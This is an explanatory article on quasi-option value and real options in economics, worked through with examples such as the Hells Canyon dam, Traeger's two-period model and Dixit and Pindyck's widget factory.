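# Quasi-option value and waiting to learn before irreversible decisions

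## Irreversible choices made under uncertainty

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the expected gain from being able to use later information if the decision-maker does not take an irreversible step now. An irreversible decision removes later options or makes them impractical to restore. For example, a government that floods a valley this year cannot act on what botanists would have told it about the valley next year. Economists developed the theory in the early 1970s, during disputes over dams, forests and roads. Research on business investment, known as real options, produced closely related results in the 1980s.

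### A dam in Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, is the deepest gorge in North America. By 1970 two power suppliers were seeking a federal licence to develop it, and the most profitable design was a large hydroelectric dam called High Mountain Sheep. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) compared building the dam with leaving the canyon wild. Krutilla had already presented much of the analysis when he testified at the licence hearings.

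Comparisons between choices under uncertainty rest on expected value, the average of a choice's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, and can take pictures there only if the weather is fine. If the trip brings a gain of 60 on a fine day and a loss of 40 on a wet one, and the two are equally likely, the expected value of going is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Staying at home has an expected value of 0, so the photographer should go.

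A dam pays off over decades, so its planners also have to discount. The discount factor, β, is what one unit of value next period is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1, and a benefit t periods away is worth β^t times the same benefit now. At a discount rate of 9% a year, β is 1/1.09, or about 0.92, and a dollar that arrives in fifty years is worth little more than a cent today. Net present value (NPV) is the expected discounted benefits of acting now minus the costs, compared with never acting. The NPV rule is to act whenever NPV is positive.

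An ordinary cost-benefit study of Hells Canyon would have favoured the dam. The power was worth about $2.9 million a year, averaged over the life of the project. The fishing and hunting that the dam would displace were worth about $895,000 in the first year, nearly half of it from angling. Fisher and colleagues objected that both values would change over time. A hydroelectric dam is worth what it saves over the next cheapest source of power, and that source gets cheaper as engineers improve it. Allowing for this reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11%, but its net present value fell by about half because its cost advantage was small. Meanwhile, the value of preservation was rising, because more people wanted wilderness each year, they had more money to spend on it, and technology could not produce another canyon. With visits growing at 10% a year and willingness to pay at 5%, the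 benefits of preservation at first grew faster than the 9% discount rate. The three economists estimated that this would last twenty years, until the canyon reached its capacity for visitors.

Nobody could price everything in the canyon (its value to science, for instance), so they calculated how large the first year's preservation benefit would have to be for preservation to be worth as much as the dam. It came to about $80,000, less than a tenth of the $895,000 from fishing and hunting alone. The least favourable combination of growth and discount rates that they reported raised the requirement to about $147,000. The dam's own present value was much more sensitive to the discount rate, falling from $18.5 million at 8% to $13.8 million at 9% and $9.9 million at 10%. They concluded that the canyon should stay wild. The values per visit, such as $5 for a day's angling and $25 for a day's big-game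 hunting, did not come from systematic demand studies, so the conclusion depends on the size of the margin.

Irreversibility plays a limited role in this calculation. Fisher and colleagues proved that it can be better to hold back development that today's benefits would justify if society will later want to undo it and cannot. But they treated the trends as known. If a dam's advantage over a wild canyon is certain to shrink, nobody gains by postponing the dam, so they concluded that it should be built at once or not at all. Planners in 1972 did not know how fast power would get cheaper, or what the canyon would be worth a generation later. Fisher and colleagues remarked that society could revisit a decision to preserve if, say, energy costs began to rise, but they put no value on being able to do so.

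### Now, later or never

The NPV rule compares acting now with never acting. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, describes most studies as taking this approach. For example, an analyst compares the expected value of clearing a forest now with that of keeping it permanently, even though the decision can often be postponed. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) makes the same point about firms, which can usually delay an investment while they learn more about prices and costs.

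An invented example shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose a dam brings a net gain of 10 this period. The next period stands for all later years, and by then ecologists will have found out what the wild canyon is worth. The dam will be worth 100 more than the canyon if the canyon proves ordinary and 80 less if it proves precious. The odds are even and β is 0.9. Building now has an NPV of 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80) = 19, so a planner who follows the NPV rule builds. A planner who waits gives up the 10, builds next period only if the canyon proves ordinary, and expects a gain of 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45.

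Three conditions together make waiting the better choice here: uncertainty about later benefits, irreversibility, and learning before the later choice. Fisher later gave the same list, which Sunstein (2008) quotes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Without uncertainty, the planner already knows what the ecologists will report, so waiting adds nothing. Without learning, the planner still knows only the odds when making the later choice. Without irreversibility, the planner can build the dam, read the report and take the dam down again, so the report is as useful after building as after waiting. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, reached the corresponding result for firms, that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of a reversible investment.

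| Situation | Expected value of building now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients present | 19 | 45 |
| No uncertainty: the later gain is certain to be 10 | 19 | 9 |
| No learning: the planner still knows only the odds | 19 | 9 |
| No irreversibility: removing the dam costs nothing | 55 | 45 |

The ecologists in this example finish their work whether or not there is a dam. People can also have reasons to delay that are unrelated to learning, for example when a project's benefits are rising on a known schedule.

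### What information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. Suppose Hosiasson's photographer gets a free, infallible weather forecast. Half the time the forecast is for sun, and the photographer makes the trip and gains 60. The other half of the time it is for rain, and the photographer stays at home. The forecast raises the expected value from 10 to 30, so it is worth 20. A forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 10. One that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a forecast of rain the trip has an expected value of 5 and the photographer goes anyway.

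None of these forecasts does any harm in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never can, for a chooser who maximises expected value and revises probabilities in the standard way. Torsell traces earlier versions of the argument to Hosiasson's 1931 paper, to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and to Leonard Savage's textbook of 1954. The proof is short. Let j stand for the available acts and k for the possible findings. Write f(j, k) for the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected value of act j once k is known. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one act for all findings, and can expect

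max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each finding, and can expect

Σ_k max_j f(j, k).

The expected value of choosing after looking is never lower than that of choosing without looking, because the person who looks can ignore what they find. The two are equal when the same act is best whatever the person finds, as with the 55% forecast. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the proof to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each state. It can't do worse than with a single national regime, since it can always give every state the same one.

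Ahmed and Salow nonetheless deny that the theorem is a platitude. In their counterexample, a person glances at an unmarked dial whose single hand points in one of sixty directions, and can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the person wrongly concludes that the number is probably even. The same kind of error occurs at every position, so anyone who can bet 60 cents to win a dollar on odd or on even would do better not to look. The case depends on people being unable to tell exactly what evidence they have received, which is a more serious worry for eyesight than for a written survey of a canyon. Bradley and Steele point out in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are too vague for single probabilities. This limit matters more for planners, few of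 whom can give exact odds on what an ecosystem will prove to be worth.

With irreversible choices, the more common difficulty is that getting information means giving something up. Good's result assumes no loss of any kind, including lost time and opportunities. The planner who waits for the ecologists gives up a period of electricity, 10 in the example above. The information cannot have a negative value, but it may be worth less than the electricity.

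### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein suggests judging irreversibility by the cost of reversal, which lies on a continuum. He sets aside the trivial sense in which every act is irreversible because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon, for example, will never get the afternoon back. A permanent loss can also be unimportant, like the loss of a wisdom tooth.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe decisions that range from easily reversible to irreversible. A manufacturer who misjudges demand in one production run can correct the mistake in the next at negligible loss, so the decision is reversible for practical purposes. If the manufacturer builds a factory of the wrong size, the money can't be recovered, though the loss to the economy as a whole is usually small. The extinction of a species and the flooding of a canyon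 are the most extreme cases, because no amount of money can undo them.

Much of what people call irreversible can be reversed, but doing so takes money or years. A felled forest may grow back through a succession of plant communities, but in high mountains or the arctic this takes centuries, if it happens at all. How complete the reversal is also depends on what people wanted from the place. Fisher and Krutilla compare a restored wilderness to a skilled forgery of a painting, which will do for most visitors but is worth far less to those who came for the original. In an earlier attempt to include natural recovery in the Hells Canyon model, Fisher and colleagues similarly cautioned that land may revert to the wild at some steady rate, but much more slowly than society would like.

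Other choices are reversible only for a time. Yellowstone's geysers could supply steam for power stations. Congress can open the park to drilling in any year, so preserving it keeps both options available. Once drilling starts, the underground pressure falls gradually, and when it has fallen far enough, Old Faithful stops permanently. Dams also become harder to reverse over time. At the Brownlee Reservoir, in the upper reaches of Hells Canyon, waterlogged banks slid into the lake when operators lowered the water. Reservoirs on muddy rivers also fill with sediment, so engineers who remove a dam decades later uncover different ground from what was flooded. The worst cases are those in which the harm appears late. Refrigerator coolants that damage the ozone layer escape mainly after owners have scrapped the machines, and the skin cancers follow later still, so by the time anyone can observe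 the damage, much of it can no longer be prevented.

A single decision can also be irreversible in more than one respect. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, treats a dam in a wild valley as the classic case. Building it permanently destroys the ecosystem and spends money that cannot be recovered. In climate policy, the environmental and financial losses come from opposite choices. Delaying emissions cuts risks irreversible warming, while cutting early commits capital that cannot be recovered, so irreversibility alone does not determine whether a government should act early or wait.

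### Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Two papers published in 1974 put a value on learning, which the Hells Canyon study had not done. One was *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974), by Kenneth Arrow, an American economist who had shared the Nobel prize two years earlier, and Anthony Fisher, one of the three economists who had studied the canyon. They considered projects whose environmental costs are uncertain, such as clear-cutting a virgin redwood forest that could be kept for recreation. They showed that in important cases the uncertainty itself reduces the net benefits of going ahead, so an efficient policy restricts the activity. The planner should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible step to account for the options it destroys. Economists came to call this reduction quasi-option value, and it applies even when the planner is not averse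 to risk.

Fisher and Krutilla later restated the argument in a simpler form, with two periods and an all-or-nothing choice. A planner who expects to learn the value of the wild land by the second period may leave it alone in the first when an otherwise identical planner, who expects to learn nothing, would develop it, but the opposite never happens. Fisher and Krutilla acknowledged that this result assumes the learning does not depend on developing the land. They thought this reasonable for wild species, because researchers discover a plant's medical uses by studying it, and clearing its habitat does not help them.

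Claude Henry, an economist working in Paris, independently reached a similar conclusion while studying a plan for a ring motorway around the city, partly through public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value, and then decide as if that value were certain, will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Henry called this the irreversibility effect, a name now used for the general claim that people who expect better information should preserve more flexibility in today's choice.

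## What quasi-option value measures

Arrow and Fisher, like Henry, found that a planner who ignores future learning favours the irreversible choice too much. A two-period model is enough to calculate by how much. Waiting provides both the chance to learn and the chance to act later even if nobody learns anything, and Traeger (2013) uses such a model in *What's the Option?* to separate the two.

### The two-period model

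In the first period, a planner either preserves a canyon or develops it, without knowing some important fact, such as what the wild canyon is worth. By the second period, the planner may have learned it. Development is permanent, so the planner can choose again in the second period only if they preserved the canyon in the first.

Let P be the value, from the second period onwards, of leaving the canyon wild, and let D be the value of developing it in the second period. Both are discounted to the present. Let w be the benefit of the wild canyon during the first period, and let E[ ] stand for expected value. The value of preserving the canyon today depends on what the planner can do next.

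| The planner | Value of preserving today |
|---|---|
| will learn before choosing again | w + E[max(P, D)] |
| may postpone, but will learn nothing | w + max(E[P], E[D]) |
| thinks it is now or never | w + E[P] |

A planner who will learn can choose the better of P and D after learning the facts, while one who will not learn has to choose whichever has the higher average. On the now-or-never view, a canyon left wild in the first period stays wild permanently.

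Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the planner preserves the canyon today:

QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

Traeger's simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being able to develop later instead of never, for a planner who will learn nothing new:

SOV = max(E[P], E[D]) − E[P].

In the invented dam example above, with the wild canyon valued at zero, D is either 90 or −72 after discounting, with even odds, so its average is 9. Preserving today is worth 45 to the planner who will learn, 9 to the planner who can only postpone, and 0 to the planner who thinks the dam must be built now or never. QOV is therefore 36 (45 − 9) and SOV is 9 (9 − 0).

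### Why it is never negative

QOV is never negative because E[max(P, D)] can't be lower than the larger of E[P] and E[D]. This follows from Good's result that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice, which applies to any choice the planner has kept open.

Fisher and Krutilla get the same result from the shape of the maximum, and their route also shows what makes QOV large or small. Write z for D − P, the advantage of developing in the second period over leaving the canyon wild. Since max(P, D) equals P + max(0, z), the definition becomes

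QOV = E[max(0, z)] − max(0, E[z]).

The graph of max(0, z) is flat at zero when z is negative and rises one for one with z when z is positive. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. For the dam, z is 90 or −72, with an average of 9. At z = 9, the line between those two points on the graph has a height of 45 and the graph has a height of 9. The difference, 36, is the QOV.

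If every possible value of z lies on the same side of the bend, the line runs along the graph and QOV is zero. For example, a planner who will want the dam whether it turns out to be worth 20 or 200 gains nothing from learning which. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi 1993) finds that in a model with many periods, learning likewise matters only if some possible findings would favor development and others would count against it.

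When a planner expects to develop the canyon, QOV comes entirely from bad news. Half the time, the ecologists report that the canyon is precious and the planner avoids a loss of 72, so QOV is 0.5 × 72 = 36. A report that the canyon is ordinary adds nothing, because the planner would have built anyway. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) likewise describes QOV as the expected loss in cases where the planner would undo the development if possible. When a planner expects to leave the canyon wild, QOV comes from good news instead, and equals the expected gain from projects that would otherwise have gone unbuilt.

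None of this requires the planner to be risk-averse. The bend in the graph reflects the freedom to choose after learning, and the calculation averages monetary benefits without adjusting for risk. Fisher and Krutilla add that the same proof works for a risk-averse planner if benefits are measured in utility instead of money.

### When waiting wins

Let B be the expected value of developing today. It is the same for all three planners in the table, because developing leaves none of them a later choice. A planner who will learn should develop today only if B is greater than w + E[max(P, D)]. Subtracting w + E[P], the value of preserving forever, from both sides gives Traeger's rule. Develop now only if

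NPV > QOV + SOV.

If the two sides are equal, the timing makes no difference. For the dam, NPV is 19 and the right-hand side is 36 + 9 = 45, so the planner should wait.

Traeger illustrates the rule with a project that costs 1 and later pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Not carrying it out is worth 0 in every case.

1. Acting now costs 1 and brings an expected payoff of 2, so NPV = 1.
2. Acting next period shifts both the cost and the payoff back by one period. Without learning, the project then has an expected value of β × 1. This is better than never acting, so SOV = β.
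3. With learning, the planner acts next period only if the project will pay 4. The expected value is 0.5 × β × (4 − 1) = 1.5β.
4. The difference between 1.5β and β is the gain from learning, so QOV = β/2. It equals the cost that the planner avoids wasting, which is 1, discounted by one period and saved half the time.

Waiting is better if 1.5β > 1, or β > 2/3. The longest worthwhile wait depends on the discount rate. At the 9% a year that Fisher and colleagues used for Hells Canyon, delaying a payment by about 4.7 years cuts its present value by a third. If research can settle the matter sooner than that, the planner should wait for it.

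If only the discount factor changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, QOV falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Learning is still worth something to anyone who waits, but QOV and SOV together come to 0.75, which is less than the 1 that the planner gets by acting now, so the planner should go ahead without the information.

The next table varies the payoff as well. Traeger also works through payoffs of 2 and 1.5, and the payoff of 20 is an added illustration.

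| Payoff if the project succeeds | β | NPV | SOV | QOV | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Act now |
| 20 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.45 | Act now |

With β at 0.9, QOV is the same for payoffs of 2, 4 and 20, because in each case learning saves the planner the same wasted cost. The loss from delay, however, varies with the payoff. Delaying a project with an NPV of 9 by one period loses 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, which is twice the QOV. In general, the loss from delay is NPV − SOV, and Traeger's rule amounts to waiting whenever QOV exceeds this loss.

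An analyst who compares QOV with NPV and leaves out SOV may act too early. With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.9, for example, QOV is 0.45 and NPV is 1, so the analyst would act now and lose 0.35 in expected value. The comparison is reliable only when QOV exceeds NPV, in which case the planner should wait and does not need to work out SOV.

### Freeman's objection

A. M. Freeman (1984) disputed Arrow and Fisher's conclusions and gave an example in which QOV appeared to be negative. In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied that Freeman had calculated a different quantity, the net benefit of preservation. This is the value of preserving today, with learning, minus the value of developing today, and it can be positive or negative.

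The dam example shows the difference. Preserving today is worth 45 and building today is worth 19, so the net benefit of preservation is 26, which equals the QOV of 36 minus the 10 of first-period electricity that the planner gives up. If the electricity were worth 50 instead, building today would be worth 59 and the net benefit of preservation would be 45 − 59 = −14. QOV would still be 36, because the ecologists' findings and the losses they could prevent would be the same. The planner should then build, even though building is irreversible and the planner knows that better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher allowed for this in 1974, when they wrote that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action without ruling it out.

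Fisher and Hanemann did accept another of Freeman's points, that QOV is a result of a well-structured decision analysis and can't be an input to one. An analyst can't measure it at the canyon beforehand, because working out what the findings are worth requires first working out what the planner would do after each possible finding. They saw QOV as the correction an analyst needs after making the mistake Henry had described, replacing uncertain quantities with their averages.

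They described this correction as a shadow tax on development, a charge that exists only in the analyst's calculations. Fisher and Krutilla had earlier described it as a subsidy to preservation. Suppose a planner in Traeger's example, with β at 0.9, considers postponing but ignores learning. Acting now is worth 1 and postponing is worth 0.9, so the planner acts. A charge of 0.45 reduces the value of acting now to 0.55, so the planner waits, as someone who had allowed for learning would have done. This correction excludes SOV because the planner has already counted the possibility of acting later. A planner who starts from the now-or-never NPV has to add both SOV and quasi-option value.

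Freeman also considered learning by doing, where the information arrives only through development. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, drilling exploratory wells is the way to find out whether the rocks off the California coast hold oil in commercial quantities. But they thought, as Fisher and Krutilla had, that in most disputes over preservation, research could settle the main uncertainty without any development. Even where learning requires development, a small amount may be enough. Freeman had assumed that any development would reveal everything, in which case a small trial is as informative as a large one.

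### A conditional value of information

QOV is a conditional value of information, because it measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to preserve in the first period. The value of information in the whole decision is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without, and the first-period choice can differ between the two plans. Some economists in the early 1980s treated QOV and the value of information as identical, but Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that they are distinct.

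Hanemann also showed that QOV is always at least as large as the value of information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove this by going through the possible cases, and the numbers in the table above illustrate each one.

- If the planner would preserve today with or without learning, the two values are equal. With a payoff of 1.5 and β at 0.9, both are 0.225.
- If learning changes the decision from acting to waiting, QOV is the larger. With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.9, the planner could have had 1 by acting now, and gets 1.35 by waiting to learn. The information is worth 0.35, while QOV is 0.45, because QOV compares learning with postponing blindly, which is worth only 0.9.
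- If the planner would act today in either case, the information is worth nothing. With a payoff of 4 and β at 0.5, QOV is nevertheless 0.25.

The remaining combination, in which a planner would preserve without the prospect of learning but develop immediately with it, can't occur in this model.

This matters when deciding how much to spend on research. In Traeger's example, a planner with β = 0.9 should pay up to 0.35 for the study. One who pays 0.40 because QOV is 0.45 would have done better to build at once. With β = 0.5, the planner should pay nothing for the study.

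### When development comes in degrees

So far the planner has had to develop the whole canyon or none of it. Fisher and Krutilla assumed that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, which also makes it best to develop all or nothing. They could extend the result to a tract divided into separate plots, each with its own proportional benefits. The planner then applies the two-period test to each plot and develops fewer of them if more information is expected. This requires that the benefits of developing one plot not depend on what happens to its neighbours, which Fisher and Krutilla doubted was realistic.

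When the planner can choose any amount of development, QOV no longer has a single natural definition. In an invented example, a planner decides how much of a 100-hectare forest to clear. In each of two periods, having x hectares cleared is worth θx − x²/2, so each additional hectare is worth 1 less than the one before. θ is 80 if the forest is ordinary and 20 if it is precious, with even odds, and there is no discounting. A planner who will learn nothing clears 50 hectares in the first period and no more. A planner who will learn θ before the second period clears only 40 in the first. If the forest proves ordinary, this planner clears another 40, for a total of 80. If it proves precious, the planner would prefer to have only 20 hectares cleared but can't restore the other 20.

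Three different numbers now have some claim to be the value of learning:

- A tax of 10 per hectare would lead a planner who ignores learning to clear 40 hectares. It equals the expected loss on the last hectare cleared, which is 20 if the forest proves precious and occurs half the time.
- The value of information in the whole decision is 300, because the best plan with learning is worth 2,800 and the best plan without it is worth 2,500.
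- For a planner who clears nothing in the first period, learning is worth 450, since it raises the value of the plan from 1,250 to 1,700.

In the all-or-nothing case, the right tax equals the conditional value of information, so early writers had no reason to distinguish them. Hanemann concluded that some of the all-or-nothing results need modifying when development can take any level. In 1985 Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" and reserving "quasi-option value" for changes in net benefits. By 1993 Graham-Tomasi preferred to use "quasi-option value" for the tax, because the tax is more closely related to how much the planner develops. The planner in this example clears less when more information will arrive later, but Hanemann showed that this does not hold in general.

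### The older option value

Quasi-option value is easily confused with option value, a term economists had been using for a different concept since 1964. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the debate over the older concept. It began when Burton Weisbrod imagined a private owner of a park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia. The owner charges each visitor the most that the visitor would pay, and closes the park if the fees do not cover the costs. Closing it could be a mistake for society, because people who might visit one day would also pay something to keep it open, and the owner has no way of charging them. Millard Long objected in 1967 that this option value was only "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", which is how much more a thing is worth to its buyers than they pay for it.

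Suppose a person has an even chance of wanting to visit the park next year, and the visit would be worth $100 more than the entrance fee. The expected consumer's surplus is $50. The option price is the most this person would pay now, whether or not they later want to visit, to be sure the park stays open. The debate settled on defining option value, in the older sense, as the option price minus the expected surplus.

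Someone to whom a dollar matters equally in all circumstances will pay at most $50, so the option value is zero. But suppose that only illness would prevent the visit, and that a dollar matters twice as much to the person when ill. Paying in advance leaves less money during illness, when it is needed most, so the person would pay at most about $33, and the option value is about −$17. If money were instead twice as valuable in the year of the visit, the option price would be about $67 and the option value would be positive.

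Charles Cicchetti and Freeman argued in 1971 that option value must be positive for people who are averse to risk. Reiling and Anderson reject the proof because it assumes that using the park without having paid for the option brings the same satisfaction as having no wish to use it, though the two outcomes are very different. Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972 that option value can be positive or negative. Fisher and Krutilla point out that preservation can also carry risks, because a valley without a dam may suffer floods or power cuts.

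The older option value depends on people's attitudes to risk and does not require learning. QOV exists even for planners who are indifferent to risk, is never negative, and is zero if no new information will arrive. A report of a negative option value is evidence against Arrow and Fisher only if it concerns the quantity they defined.

Negative figures can also come from a different definition in the newer literature. The OECD chapter defines QOV as the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two now-or-never choices. For Traeger's project, this gives 0.35 when β is 0.9 and −0.25 when β is 0.5. Nobody is obliged to wait, so if negative values are replaced with zero, the result is the Dixit–Pindyck option value used in research on business investment.

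### Estimating it without counting it twice

Cost-benefit analysts often add up everything that people value about a natural area, such as visiting it, drawing water from it, or knowing that it exists, and call the sum its total economic value. The OECD chapter warns that QOV does not belong in this sum, although analysts often include it. The value of a canyon's fishing depends on the canyon and the people who fish there, whereas QOV depends on the decision being made. If the government cancels the ecologists' research, QOV falls to zero, but the value of the fishing stays the same.

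A comparison of acting now and waiting already includes quasi-option value (QOV) if it allows for what the planner will do after each finding. Adding QOV again can reverse the decision. In Traeger's example with β at 0.6, acting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, including a QOV of 0.3, so the planner should act. An analyst who adds the 0.3 again as a separate benefit of preservation would value waiting at 1.2 and wrongly recommend it.

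Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper gives an example of a correct calculation. It concerns a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, the plant is perennial, so a successful hybrid could save farmers the cost of replanting every year. Fisher and Hanemann estimated the value of preserving its habitat while researchers found out whether this would work. They assumed a 25% chance of any benefit from preservation, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance of a benefit from development, up to $7 billion. On these assumptions, the expected future benefit is much higher for development ($3.111 billion) than for preservation ($0.763 billion).

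QOV nevertheless came to $328 million. The planner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. The large difference in expected future benefits does not enter the comparison, because a planner who waits can still develop later. Waiting has value because the planner may find out that development would have been a mistake. The probabilities are assumptions, and researchers had already discovered the plant, so the figure illustrates the method but is little guide to the value of the real habitat.

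Fisher and Hanemann also suggested asking planners directly what they would pay to have the information before their next decision, provided they do not develop in the meantime. The OECD chapter describes a later survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008), which put a similar question to 158 members of the public about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The researchers estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the cleanup now rather than take another year to learn what it was worth to them. On average, it came to more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. The chapter also reports a study of Costa Rica's forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found a smaller role for learning. Uncertainty about the forests' value did justify keeping more of them, but the amount worth keeping depended much more on ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits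 to the rest of the world and how quickly forests will gain value as they become scarcer.

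## Real options and the best time to invest

The planner in the two-period model has one later chance to act, but firms often have many. A company that owns a building site can build this year, next year or in twenty years, and wants to know how long to wait. Economists call this a real option, the right but not the obligation to make a real investment or commitment at a time of one's choosing. Their methods come from finance, where in 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options on shares.

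### A postponable investment as a call option

A call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price. If the exercise price is 50 and the share rises to 70, the holder can pay 50 and gain 20. If the share falls to 30, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only what the option cost. Pindyck points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm that can postpone an investment is in much the same position. It can pay a known cost for a project whose value fluctuates, and if the value falls, it need not pay.

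| Call option | Postponable investment |
|---|---|
| Exercise price | Cost of the project |
| Share price | Present value of the project's income |
| Dividends that go to shareholders but not to the option holder | Income that the firm loses by waiting |
| Expiry date | Date on which the opportunity lapses, if it ever does |

Exercising an option uses it up, so a firm that invests today gives up the chance to decide later as well as paying for the project. Pindyck counts the value of that chance as part of the cost of investing. If a share pays no dividend, the holder of a call option on it loses nothing by waiting until the expiry date, but a large dividend can make it worth buying the share early. Similarly, a firm has more reason to invest promptly when the project would already be earning a good income.

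### Dixit and Pindyck's factory

The standard example comes from Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which brought real options to a wide audience. A firm can build a widget factory for 1,600. The factory will make one widget a year forever and has no running costs, but it has no other use and no resale value. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

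1. Building now brings in 200 at once and an average of 200 in every later year. At 10% interest, 200 a year forever is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000, so NPV is 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 600.
2. If the firm waits and the price rises, the factory will be worth 3,300 next year, and building it will bring a gain of 1,700. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 1,100 and the firm won't build. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,700/1.1 = 773 today.

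The firm should wait, even though the project's NPV is well above zero. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) uses the same factory to separate the different option values. Postponing the decision without learning anything has an expected value of (2,200 − 1,600)/1.1 = 545. This is the simple option value (SOV), since never building is worth zero. Learning raises the value of waiting from 545 to 773, so QOV is 227 (figures are rounded, so some sums are off by one). The Dixit–Pindyck option value, 773 − 600 = 173, is the value of being free to choose now or later minus the value of a now-or-never choice.

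The firm gains 227 by learning, but delay reduces that gain to 173. A firm that waits loses the first year's income of 200 and saves 145 in present value by paying the 1,600 a year later, for a net loss of about 55.

Pindyck's 1990 paper uses a factory of half the size, and its results carry over to the larger one. If the larger factory costs less than about 1,283, the firm should build at once. If it costs between about 1,283 and 2,200, NPV is positive, but the firm should still wait. At the original cost of 1,600, waiting is better unless the chance of a price rise is above 88%. At 85%, for example, building now has an NPV of 1,300, but waiting is worth 1,314.

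Option traders would also arrive at 773, without needing to know anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose the firm borrows 8.5 widgets and sells them for 1,700, promising to return the widgets next year and pay a fee of 20 on each. If the price rises, replacing the widgets costs 2,550, but the firm makes 1,700 on its factory. If the price falls, replacing them costs 850 and the firm doesn't build. Either way, it owes 1,020 after the fee of 170. It can put aside 927 of the sale proceeds today, which will grow to 1,020 at 10% interest, and keep the other 773. The opportunity to build must be worth that much, because the firm can turn it into that much cash without risk.

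### The dispute over the two option values

For several years economists disagreed about whether QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value were the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were formally equivalent. Fisher, who had helped to invent QOV, thought this equivalence would let environmental economists borrow freely from the much larger literature on business investment.

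Fisher compared the value of the opportunity with and without learning. A planner who won't learn can act now or postpone, and takes the better option. Fisher then cancelled terms as though this planner would always postpone. In the factory example, however, the firm that won't learn would build now, because building now is worth 600 and postponing is worth 545. The difference between the values with and without learning is therefore 773 − 600 = 173, whereas QOV is 773 − 545 = 228.

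Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in the proof. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and the value of postponing regardless of uncertainty. For the factory, the second part is 545 − 600 = −55. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, thought that Fisher had overlooked investors who would act at once if they expected to learn nothing. They thought Mensink and Requate had overlooked those who would wait anyway, for whom the two values can be equal. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the values are equal only in special cases.

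Traeger gave the exact relation, which can be written as

Dixit–Pindyck value = max(0, QOV + SOV − max(0, NPV)).

Changing the cost of the factory shows how the two values move apart.

| Cost of factory | NPV | SOV | QOV | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 909 | 45 | 0 | Build |
| 1,600 | 600 | 545 | 227 | 173 | Wait |
| 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | Wait |

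At a cost of 1,200, learning would help a firm that had decided to wait, but the firm does better by building now. At 2,200, a firm that couldn't learn would gain nothing by building now or later, so all the value of waiting comes from learning and the two measures agree.

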